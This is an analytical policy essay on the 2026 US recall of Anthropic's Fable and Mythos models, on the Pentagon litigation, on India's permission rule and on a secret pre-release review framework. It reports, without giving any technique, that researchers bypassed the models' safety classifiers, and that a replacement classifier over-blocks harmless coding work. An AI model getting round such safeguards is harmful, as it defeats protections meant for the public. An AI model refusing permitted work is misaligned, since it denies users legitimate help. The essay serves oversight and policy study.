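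Anthropic's comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained, so it can't rule out that a determined attacker could have developed the technique further. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives some reason for caution. According to Anthropic's documentation for Fable, the UK AI Security Institute developed a bypass for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, agentic tasks within days. Anthropic replies that nobody has found a universal bypass, one that would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour.

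The two sides disagreed mostly about M, the harm from leaving a dangerous model in use. If public models could already do everything the bypass allowed, leaving Fable online added almost no harm, and even certainty that the bypass worked would not justify a recall. If the bypass was an early sign that the public could reach Mythos's abilities, even a fairly small chance of that might justify one. Officials had only one evening and one morning to find out which was true.

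The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, later examined Fable's safeguards from before the recall and after the fix. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that other officials had treated as a security threat. But this is Anthropic's summary of their opinion, and it covers the safeguards as a whole and doesn't address how dangerous Amazon's bypass was. On 26 June, CNAS still regarded the severity of the bypass as contested.

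### Was the order arbitrary?

No published standard stated how serious a bypass had to be before the government would recall a model. Press accounts summarised by Herrera and Nolan say officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Anthropic and CNAS say no developer can currently guarantee that, so such a rule would justify recalling any model at any time. One official gave Axios a narrower test, which would require models at or above Mythos's level to go through the administration. The R Street Institute objects that this amounts to the compulsory licensing that Trump's executive order had disclaimed ten days earlier.

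Officials also gave Anthropic little explanation. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. Harvard Law Review's essay, written after Bloomberg published the letter, confirms that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses he had in mind. Anthropic already knew about the bypass from Amazon, so withholding details from the company protected little and made the order harder to contest, though a government may have good reason to keep a working attack technique out of the public record.

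Comments by people on the government's side suggest that Anthropic's manner also mattered. Officials complained that the company had failed to "honor" the voluntary executive order. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the recall would not have happened if Anthropic had taken the issue seriously and moved to fix the bypass or pause access. Another suggested that if a perfect fix proved impossible, the solution might be a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". Neither Anthropic nor a court can know in advance whether the company meets that standard.

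Only Anthropic received such a letter, at a time when it was fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls, though a White House official told Axios that the two disputes were unrelated. The administration said it singled out Anthropic because no other company's models reached the level of Mythos. That answers the charge of favouritism if officials were worried about Mythos's abilities, but it is less convincing if they were worried about what Amazon obtained from Fable, since Anthropic's tests found that other companies' models could produce the same results. Two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which weakens the theory that officials simply wanted to punish Anthropic.

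The recall of Mythos 5 is harder to explain than the recall of Fable 5. Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to vetted partners. Worry about access from China would better explain why the government recalled it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the department considered "diversion risks" before it restored some partners' access, which fits that explanation. Without published reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the government recalled both models for the same reason.

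Some critics of the order still think the government should have the power to issue one. *The Once and Future Fable 3*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the episode "about as stupid as it could have been", but says the White House needs to be able to demand that a company take a model like Fable offline. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy in the State Department and the White House, defended the idea of regulating such models in Schneider's *Emergency Pod* (2026) but called the government's approach ad hoc. He said he did not know whether the problem had to be fixed within half a day or whether there was more time for discussion. Anthropic, which already favoured a power to block releases, asked in its statement for a statutory process that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts".

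CNAS proposes a process in which CAISI and the NSA would receive reports of bypasses, reproduce them, try them on other companies' models, and judge how dangerous the results were. The response could then range from a patch to identity checks for users to cutting off public access. In the Fable case, comparing models before deciding would have tested Anthropic's main argument while the model was still online or briefly paused. A real emergency might not leave time for this, so a law would also need to allow a brief suspension that expires unless the testers confirm the danger.

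### What the order achieved

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When Fable blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, answers instead. The company acknowledges that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how many more.

By Anthropic's account, the gain in safety was small. It had deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous. It says Amazon's technique got only into this safety margin. If Anthropic is right, the order made Fable less useful to programmers in return for a little extra caution. If the government is right, the fix closed a route to Mythos's abilities. Either way, the order probably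 caused the fix, because Anthropic is unlikely to have rushed to block behaviour it considered harmless without government pressure.

The settlement also produced commitments. Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to a Reuters report carried by the German broadcaster DW. Anthropic's own list goes further:

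- Officials will get earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- Anthropic will investigate significant bypasses quickly, tell the government about them, and share the new safeguards for testing.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard.

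Anthropic says the commitments partly reflect nearly two years of work with the government on testing. Before the recall, it had already worked with officials to test Fable's safeguards. The promised early access to the safeguards as well as the models could still matter, because officials might learn about a weakness before the public has the model. No statute enforces the commitments, but Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose controls, which gives officials continuing leverage over the company. Bove noted that the chance of another shutdown could also weigh on Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public.

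Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of bypasses. The draft scores a bypass on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score very low on the first criterion and low on the second. But Anthropic also described the technique as simple, which could raise its scores on the other two. A shared scale could give officials the trigger they lacked in June. It also risks regulatory capture, because officials would use it to judge several of the companies drafting it. CNAS's proposal has similar criteria but gives the scoring to government testers.

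### The cost to defenders

The recall removed tools that security teams use to find and repair flaws. On 14 June Stamos and other security specialists sent Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, an open letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", asking them to lift the controls. More than 40 people had signed by that evening, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. By 16 June nearly 150 had signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" and that no real risk justified it.

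Two of their arguments are in tension. They said that other public models could do what had alarmed the government, and that defenders badly needed the models back. But if Fable gave attackers little extra help with the kind of task in Amazon's report, defenders lost little on those tasks when it was recalled. Fable may have been better at other parts of defenders' work, but the case that defenders needed the models back is stronger for Mythos 5. Anthropic describes it as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, and had given it only to organisations it trusted to use it defensively.

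Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported that Anthropic had given more than 150 organisations access to Mythos earlier that month. American partners on the approved list waited two weeks for Mythos 5 to return, and foreign ones waited longer. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reported that some American partners kept access to an earlier preview version throughout, which would have reduced their loss.

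The damage extended beyond the organisations that lost access. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls*, a statement from a group of security specialists, pointed out that many maintainers of the open-source software Americans depend on are not US citizens, and that attackers are exploiting newly reported flaws increasingly quickly. Even a two-week gap could therefore leave some flaws open for longer, though nobody can say how many the missing models would have found. Attackers could also keep using Kimi and other Chinese models, which the order did not restrict. The order would have made defenders safer overall only if Fable or Mythos had offered attackers something they could not get elsewhere.

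### Whether developers became less open

The recall offers some evidence on whether a halt power makes developers report less or keep their best models in-house. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls*, a forum essay, warned that US developers might slow down because they could not tell what they were allowed to release, or even to use internally. McGuire expected other companies to be asking whether they would receive a letter once someone found a fault in their models. Security specialists told Axios that developers might instead remove model capabilities that defenders rely on.

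The last prediction has come closest to being true. Moussouris said that no fix could satisfy the government without making Fable less useful to defenders, and Anthropic's new classifier blocks more harmless work than before. But that is one change to one model, and Anthropic said it would keep trying to reduce the false alarms.

In the publicly known cases, developers have given the government more access to their models since June. Anthropic promised officials earlier access. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to the government before its limited release in late June and told it which partners would take part. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* notes that OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI also disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion three weeks after the controls ended.

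The recall has not caused any visible retreat into secrecy, but that doesn't show that companies are telling officials everything they should. One person familiar with the recall told Axios that its ultimate effect would be that "Companies will not screw with the White House", and companies that give early access out of fear may not give frank warnings with it. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion, so OpenAI could not count on keeping its part in it secret. A developer that successfully hid a dangerous model would leave no public sign of it.

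The recall may also change how companies report on one another. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and uses its models, gave the notice that led to the recall, and an Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked about having "snitched". Some companies may now hesitate to report a bypass if the government might respond by switching off a product they depend on. Others may call a senior official in the hope of getting a competitor's best model taken off the market, though there is no evidence that any caller in June had that motive. CNAS proposes requiring officials to reproduce a reported bypass before acting. This would protect developers from exaggerated reports and make companies with genuine warnings more confident that officials will respond proportionately.

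## Political motives: the Pentagon's action against Anthropic and India's 2024 permission rule

Nobody outside the government could check why officials recalled Anthropic's models in June 2026, because the government published no reasons and no court ruled on the order. The company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon left far more evidence. The government had to produce its records, and two courts reached opposite conclusions about whether officials had punished Anthropic for its opinions. In India, the government told companies to get permission before releasing untested AI models, a week after a minister objected to a chatbot's answer about the prime minister.

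Both cases are evidence of how officials might use a halt power against a company that had displeased them, although neither government used a halt power written for AI. The Pentagon stopped buying Claude and told its contractors to stop too, but the public could still use it. India's ministry issued an advisory under its internet rules.

### From a contract dispute to a ban

Most of the known facts about the Pentagon's action against Anthropic come from Judge Rita Lin's ruling of 27 August 2026 in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. ("Department of War" is the administration's name for the Pentagon.) US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets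 by itself. The Pentagon nevertheless gave the company a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, a contract worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

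On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on the systems they help to build. It might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

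The only analysis of the risk was a four-page memo dated three days after those announcements. In it, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also wrote that the risk had grown because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

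### Why the two courts disagreed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws that send challenges to different courts, so the company sued twice. Lin ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She also found the designation before her arbitrary and unlawful, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026).

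| | Judge Lin, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors, and one designation | The other designation only |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | The same kinds of act, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
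| Test for retaliation | Speech was a substantial motive, and the government can't show that it would have acted anyway | The company must prove that its speech caused the action |

The measures before Lin were therefore much harder to defend as military caution. Trump's ban covered agencies with no national-security role, and the government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors. The law she had to apply was also narrower. She read it as aimed at covert attacks, and an open disagreement over contract terms is not a covert attack.

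The appeals court's majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under the broader law. Anthropic's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, and a dispute about its use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether it would work when needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not authorise the exclusion. Frazier (2026) similarly argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

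Lin interpreted the same technical facts differently. Nobody disputed that Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down Claude once the Pentagon has it, or that the Pentagon tests each model before using it. The government eventually stopped arguing that Anthropic had a back door. The one refusal in Lin's record involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. The majority's worry still partly holds, because a restriction that Anthropic trains into a model stays there without remote access. But the Pentagon could look for such restrictions in its own tests, and Lin found no evidence that those tests were inadequate.

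Both courts relied on the same sequence of events to judge motive. Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument that the Pentagon kept negotiating even though Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding and Amodei had published a long article on AI weapons in January 2026. In the majority's account, the Pentagon acted only when the company rejected the Pentagon's term. Lin replied, in effect, that the restrictions had also existed for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. Talk of a designation began only after the dispute reached the press, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement.

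Timing can't show whether the government acted because of Anthropic's refusal or its speech, because the statement of 26 February both rejected a contract term and criticised the government. Much therefore depended on who had the burden of proof. Lin required the government to show that it would have done the same to a company that refused quietly, and it could not. The appeals court instead required Anthropic to show that its speech was the cause.

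Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority on one point, since he offered to drop the threat if Anthropic accepted the contract term. But the offer also undermines the official reason for the designation, because a company that might sabotage military software would not become trustworthy by signing a contract. The most likely explanation is that the contract dispute caused the break and anger at Anthropic's public stance made the penalty harsher. A government that only wanted a more compliant supplier could have switched to one without stopping an army caterer from using Claude for its accounts.

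The Pentagon still had a legitimate interest in the dispute. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vital supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. The appeals court's majority was also reluctant to second-guess such judgments. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes its view that the President and the Secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

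Anthropic's victory in California did not end its exclusion from defence work. A week after Lin's ruling, Michael announced that the company was still a designated supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The appeals court had refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It reasoned that the financial harm to one company was "relatively contained" and that judges should not manage military purchasing during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

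On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson, the dissenter, so the judges did not divide strictly by party, though the split may look partisan because Trump appointed both judges in the majority and Biden appointed Lin.

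Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without findings or process.

### India's two-week permission rule

In February 2024 an Indian user asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had described some of his policies as fascist. Screenshots suggested it gave more guarded answers to the same question about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky. On 23 February Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior minister for information technology, wrote on X that the answer about Modi broke India's internet rules and criminal code. Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem and that Gemini was not always reliable on politics and current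 events.

On 1 March, seven weeks before voting began in a general election, Chandrasekhar's ministry sent online platforms an advisory. They had to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users, and to label those models as fallible. They also had to make sure that AI did not threaten the electoral process, and to report their compliance within 15 days. The ministry did not explain how much testing was enough or how long it would take to decide on requests for permission.

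Entrepreneurs and investors protested. On 4 March Chandrasekhar said the advisory was meant for large platforms and not for start-ups, but its text contained no such exemption. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that still required labels but no longer required permission or a compliance report. No refusal of permission became public in those two weeks.

The evidence of a political motive is weaker in India's case than in the Pentagon's records. The order of events suggests one, and a minister had publicly treated an answer about his own party's leader as illegal. However, the advisory applied to every platform and followed one from December 2023 about deepfakes. There were also nonpolitical reasons to doubt that Gemini was ready. In the same week, Google had stopped it from generating pictures of people after users complained about historical inaccuracies.

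Officials could have used a vague approval rule for political ends even if they had written it in good faith. A company that needed permission, and knew what had angered the minister, had a reason to make its chatbot more careful about Modi. China goes further and tests chatbots' political answers before release. On 12 March Google announced that Gemini would decline many questions about the Indian election. In December it had promised similar limits for other elections, so the advisory may have had nothing to do with this. Courts have little to review when a company gives way quietly, and in India public criticism, not a judge, ended the permission rule.

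### Would a statute replace these tools or add another?

Both governments stretched powers that legislators had created for other purposes. Supporters of a halt statute argue that clear rules would restrain officials as well as companies. For example, a statute could require officials to find that a model is dangerous, based on tests they also run on rival models. A company's contract terms or its chief executive's essays would then be irrelevant to the decision.

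The Pentagon litigation gives this argument some support, because Anthropic won under the law that required an adversary and lost under the one that covered any person. Lin had other grounds for her ruling, but the wording clearly helped Anthropic. Vague wording also encourages officials to try broad uses of their power. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, criticizes the appeals ruling for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors less certain how the rules apply to them.

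Opponents of a halt statute can point to the same litigation. The narrow law didn't stop Hegseth from using the broad one as well, and when Lin struck down one designation, the other kept Anthropic out. A halt statute could give officials another, more powerful option. Anthropic estimated that the Pentagon's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, but it could still sell Claude to everyone else. A halt would take the model away from every customer at once, so the threat alone might change what a company says in public. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Cato Institute, 2026), Londono argues that the government's power to punish AI companies already has few clear limits and that setting them is as urgent as regulating the companies.

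Secrecy could weaken the safeguards in even a careful statute. An analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, examines a clause that can bar court review when the government limits disclosure of a supply-chain finding. According to the analysis, Anthropic had several ways around the clause. The Pentagon filed its whole record publicly, so Lin could see that the memo came after the decision. A halt statute with a similar clause might hide that kind of evidence.

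A narrow statute would probably reduce abuse only if it also kept officials from using other laws for the same purpose. It could require officials who want to stop a model because of its abilities to use the new procedure instead of export controls or supply-chain law. Governments would still, rightly, choose their own suppliers, so a president could still punish a developer by cancelling its contracts. But the developer would keep its other customers, and courts would have fewer laws to reconcile.

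### Signs of a political motive

The most useful evidence of a political motive is unequal treatment of similar models. If officials stop one developer's model and leave a rival with the same abilities and equally weak safeguards on sale, danger can't explain the difference. The Pentagon case lacks a clear comparison, because Hegseth said no other supplier had raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban, reportedly with an agreed "safety layer". If its terms matched Anthropic's, the Pentagon treated the two companies unequally. But Amodei dismissed that layer as "safety theater" in an internal memo. If he was right, the two companies' terms differed, which helps the Pentagon's case.

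Missing reasons are weaker evidence of a political motive, because honest officials sometimes withhold them too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that officials with a political motive withhold their reasons 80% of the time and honest officials 60% of the time. An observer who put the chance of a political motive at 20% should then raise it only to 25% when officials withhold their reasons. Silence becomes stronger evidence as the emergency passes. Reasons that officials write after announcing a decision deserve more suspicion than reasons they write before it.

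Officials' public remarks can be much more revealing, but judges differ on how to use them. The appeals court's majority thought heated rhetoric was seldom a sound basis for judging an action's legality, and noted that Hegseth's post also dealt with the contract. Lin treated the insults as direct evidence of motive. Remarks deserve most weight when they come from the person who made the decision and concern the company's politics rather than its product. Trump's post meets both conditions. Chandrasekhar's complaint was about the product, but he was objecting to a political opinion.

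Officials' conduct can also contradict the danger they describe. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had considered compelling it to supply the military. By April the White House was discussing how to work with the company on Mythos, and the National Security Agency was reportedly using the model. Lin thought none of this was consistent with a real fear of sabotage. If a government ordered a model stopped, the equivalent would be officials who keep using a model they have called too dangerous for anyone else, or who lift the order after an apology though the model has not changed.

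## The unpublished US review framework and the delay of GPT-5.6

Outsiders can check whether officials treat similar models alike only if they know the rules and can see how officials apply them. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models before release. His administration finished the rules by August but did not publish them. By then OpenAI had delayed the public release of its GPT-5.6 models by 13 days at the White House's request. Neither episode involved a legal order to stop a release, but together they are the best American evidence for the objection that halt powers lead to arbitrary delay.

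### What the June order set up

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. He gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of what models can do in cyber operations. A model that scores above a threshold set by the NSA's director becomes a "covered frontier model".

In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework that would let a developer ask officials whether a model is covered and give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The framework would also help choose "trusted partners", which are organisations that the government allows to use a model early, while others may not.

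The 30 days run until the developer gives the model to trusted partners, although many press reports described them as running until public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves. Public release could therefore come long after the 30 days end.

The draft had allowed 90 days. Tillipman (2026) writes in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. One objection was that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. Twelve days later Trump signed the shorter version, with a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

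That clause creates no new power to license models, but it doesn't remove any power that agencies already have, and another clause expressly preserves those powers. The Commerce Department could therefore use export law against Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order's wording. The order also gives developers no rights they can enforce in court, so a company that disagrees with the NSA's decision has no remedy under the order.

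### Thirteen days

On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that GPT-5.6 would go only to a small group of partners at first because the government had asked for a limited release, The Information reported. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios reported that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

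The limited preview began on 26 June with around 20 government-approved organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had planned an open launch for that day. CAISI then examined the models while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the company had a "green light" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026), and on 9 July OpenAI released the models to everyone.

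The government gave its reason only in general terms. According to DW, officials worried that foreign militaries or intelligence services could use such models to find flaws in software. A source told Axios that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that the administration wanted to be sure of the model's safeguards. The blogger thezvi, in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, doubted the comparison to Mythos.

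OpenAI's own figures partly support each side. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with an earlier Mythos version on one test of attacking software, while producing only about a third as much text. But when OpenAI tested Sol on two web browsers, the model found flaws and the building blocks of an attack without combining them into a complete working attack by itself. Mythos had been so worrying because it could take that last step. OpenAI had an interest in finding that Sol fell short, and it admitted that tests can't capture every way someone might use a model.

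The preview also delayed the public release of Terra, a cheaper model that OpenAI described as roughly equal to GPT-5.5, which was already public. If the two models also had similar cyber abilities, the two-week delay protected nobody. It is unclear whether officials asked for the delay or OpenAI chose to launch the whole series together.

OpenAI publicly objected to the process while complying with it. It wrote that this kind of process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners", and that it had agreed because doing so was the strongest path to a wide release within weeks. In the same post, OpenAI also cited its own uncertainty about Sol's abilities as a reason for a phased release. It might therefore have staged the launch somewhat anyway, although Altman's remark about an open launch suggests otherwise.

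### How a request became a condition

A White House official denied that the government had approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI also described its case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. Both statements are legally correct, but OpenAI made its choice twelve days after the government forced a rival to withdraw its best models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls that recall an implicit threat to every later model.

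A rough calculation shows why a company would comply. Agreeing to the request delayed OpenAI's release by 13 days, while Anthropic's Fable was offline for 19 days. Judged only by days lost, refusing would have been the worse choice if the chance of a similar recall was above 13/19, or about 68%. But when Altman spoke to his staff, Fable had been offline for 12 days and nobody knew when it would return. If a company feared a 60-day recall, the threshold would drop to about 22%. A recall also does more damage per day than a delay, because customers already rely on the model.

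Government contracts add indirect pressure to take part in the review. Tillipman, a specialist in public procurement, describes how an agency buying AI services could give a better rating to suppliers whose models have gone through the review, without requiring it. Companies would then take part to win contracts, and the review could later become a minimum requirement. FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services, similarly began as guidance, became a practical requirement for selling to agencies, and eventually entered statute. Contractors could also pass the requirement down to their own suppliers, so it might reach a developer that had never signed a government contract.

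Tillipman's account is a forecast, and it isn't needed to explain the delay of GPT-5.6. But the pressure Tillipman describes would remain under an administration that never threatened anyone. By 21 July, Google had also given the government a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before release.

### Why unstated criteria make delay the default

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, had predicted that the order would become a compulsory approval system. On 26 June, in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he wrote that nobody knew what a company had to do to pass, not even the officials. He thought they did not know which safety practices would make them comfortable with the public release of a model as capable as Mythos, so they would answer "no" each time a developer asked.

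Officials' incentives make this plausible. An official who clears a model that later helps an attacker can expect blame, while another week of testing burdens the developer and its customers instead. A written standard lets the developer show that it has complied and gives the official something to cite if something goes wrong. Without one, no test result is clearly sufficient, so waiting is always safer for the official.

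Ball's prediction was too strong. The government lifted its controls on Fable on 30 June, and GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July, both before officials had finished the framework. But both delays ended through negotiation, which taught the next developer little about what it would have to show. Officials may have had private criteria by July, though nothing public indicates what they were.

Ball also doubted that the government had the staff to write a good standard. Officials had dismissed a new head of CAISI within days of hiring him, and the rest of its staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the spring and early summer. CAISI did test GPT-5.6, so it could evidently do some of this work by July. Ball disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI, which gave him an interest in the matter, but he also called the government's safety concerns legitimate and wrote that it was right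 to act.

Ball's estimate of the commercial harm depends on how quickly models age. Developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competition cuts their margins. If that period lasts four months, a 13-day delay uses up about 11% of it, a 30-day review 25%, and the 90 days in the draft order 75%. The loss is this large only if rivals keep to their own schedules. Ball also argues that delay harms safety, because developers learn how well their safeguards work from large-scale use, and 20 organisations use a model much less than the public would.

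### The framework from August to November

The agencies finished the framework by their 1 August deadline. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, is suing to obtain it. Its *Complaint* (2026) quotes an unnamed White House official who acknowledged that the framework was not classified but said this "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On 4 August officials went through the framework with a group of companies. *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended.

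*Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) describes parts of the text, based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers models that are closed (the developer doesn't publish the weights), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the 30 days, the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies share the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their final form.

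This scope excludes open models, for which review before release is most useful because no government can recall published weights. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported a day later that officials were considering adding them.

Secrecy may also weaken the review itself. The process is voluntary, and people in the industry told Semafor that companies that officials had not briefed might stay out because they knew too little about it. The administration would not publish the framework but was planning a public event to promote it.

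Protect Democracy requested the framework's text, but not the classified benchmark, from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August, and sued on 1 September. By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found nearly all of them redacted. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but in November the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed matters still unsettled in October, including whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

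### Who gains

More than 25 groups from the left and right asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), argued that rules known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies and encourage regulatory capture. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026) explains that a developer that knows what a review requires can build for it, while others have to guess. Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) reported that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of their conversations.

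The leaked terms weaken this argument. If the framework covers only the most capable closed models, most small developers have no review to prepare for. The two companies known to have lost time, Anthropic and OpenAI, are among the largest. Secrecy matters more to a company approaching the frontier, because it can't tell when the framework will cover it or how long a review might take.

Large developers have a clearer advantage in the negotiations. OpenAI could keep experts in Washington until officials were satisfied, which a company with one small technical team could hardly do. Discussing a classified threshold in detail presumably also requires staff with security clearances, which companies that already work for the Pentagon have. Altman said the June order "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step. Large companies may prefer rules they can help shape, even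 if those rules sometimes delay them.

Trusted partners gain more directly. For 13 days, about 20 organisations could use GPT-5.6 to search their own software for flaws while their competitors could not. The order's stated purpose is to strengthen critical infrastructure, which would justify giving early access to organisations that run power grids or hospitals. But the government has published neither its selection criteria nor a list of the partners, so outsiders cannot check whether it chose them for that purpose. The law firm A&O Shearman soon advised companies to approach agencies early and position themselves for selection.

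The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party's national committee early access before an election and refusing the other's. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but the example shows how secrecy would hide favouritism, since a rejected applicant can't see who succeeded or why.

### Is a short, secret review a small price?

Two weeks is a short wait for a model that might help attackers break into hospitals or banks. If every frontier model waited 13 days, the public would always be using models 13 days behind the best available, but that gap would not grow with each release unless the reviews also slowed the development of the next model. De Mooy (2026), one of the framework's sharper critics, accepts in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that reviewing such models before release is reasonable in principle.

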